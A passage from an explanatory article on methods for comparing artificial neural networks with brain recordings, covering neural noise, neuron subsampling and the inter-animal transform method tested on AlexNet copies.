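With real neural noise, discriminability also depends on how the response is distributed across neurons. Suppose a stimulus raises one neuron from silence to an average of 5 spikes, while in another population it raises two neurons from silence to averages of 3 and 4 spikes. The Euclidean distance from silence is 5 in both populations. If the noise is independent Poisson and the stimulus is present on half the trials, a decoder that reports the stimulus whenever any neuron fires makes errors on 0.34% of trials in the first population and 0.05% in the second.

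Bertram and colleagues also selected small groups of neurons from recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex. About 5% of the neurons were enough to bring most scores close to their maximum. A network could therefore match a brain area's matrix through a small share of its units, even if the other units do something else. The choice of neurons did affect the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which fell from 0.80 to 0.20 on one set of gratings when the selected neurons all responded in similar ways.

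The researchers argue that the usual scores show how well a decoder can read out a population for a given set of stimuli, but not how the population is organized. They do not reject the scores, but a claim that a network resembles a brain area in its mechanism also requires evidence about the individual neurons.

### The case for continuing the comparisons

A model can still be rejected despite these problems. The older models in Cadieu and colleagues' comparison failed to support object recognition even though the comparison allowed for noise and the number of recording sites. Arbitrary scales and symmetries may also make two animals differ, so if a brain area in one animal matches the same area in another animal much better than it matches a network, these ambiguities alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

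In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) turn this into a method. They look for the most restrictive kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's neural responses from another's, then allow only that kind between a network and a brain. The mapping has to work in both directions, as it would between two animals.

The first test used copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each copy's units had Poisson-like noise to make them more like neurons. Linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well. The copies were much more alike before the activation function, the nonlinear step that produces a unit's output. Undoing this step, applying a linear mapping and then reapplying the activation function gave much better predictions.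 This method also distinguished the layers better than linear regression or representational similarity analysis did.

The exact activation function of real neurons is unknown. In the simulated population, an approximate version of the mapping still beat linear regression, but by a smaller margin. Thobani and colleagues report that their mappings for mice and humans predicted neural activity accurately and also distinguished between brain areas. A mapping can therefore predict accurately without leading researchers to accept the wrong mechanism.

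Researchers can also test networks against behavior, for example with the image distortions that Feather and colleagues designed to tell networks apart. The observers' own noise then limits what they notice, but the networks' predictions are still based on the assumption that every unit has equal noise.
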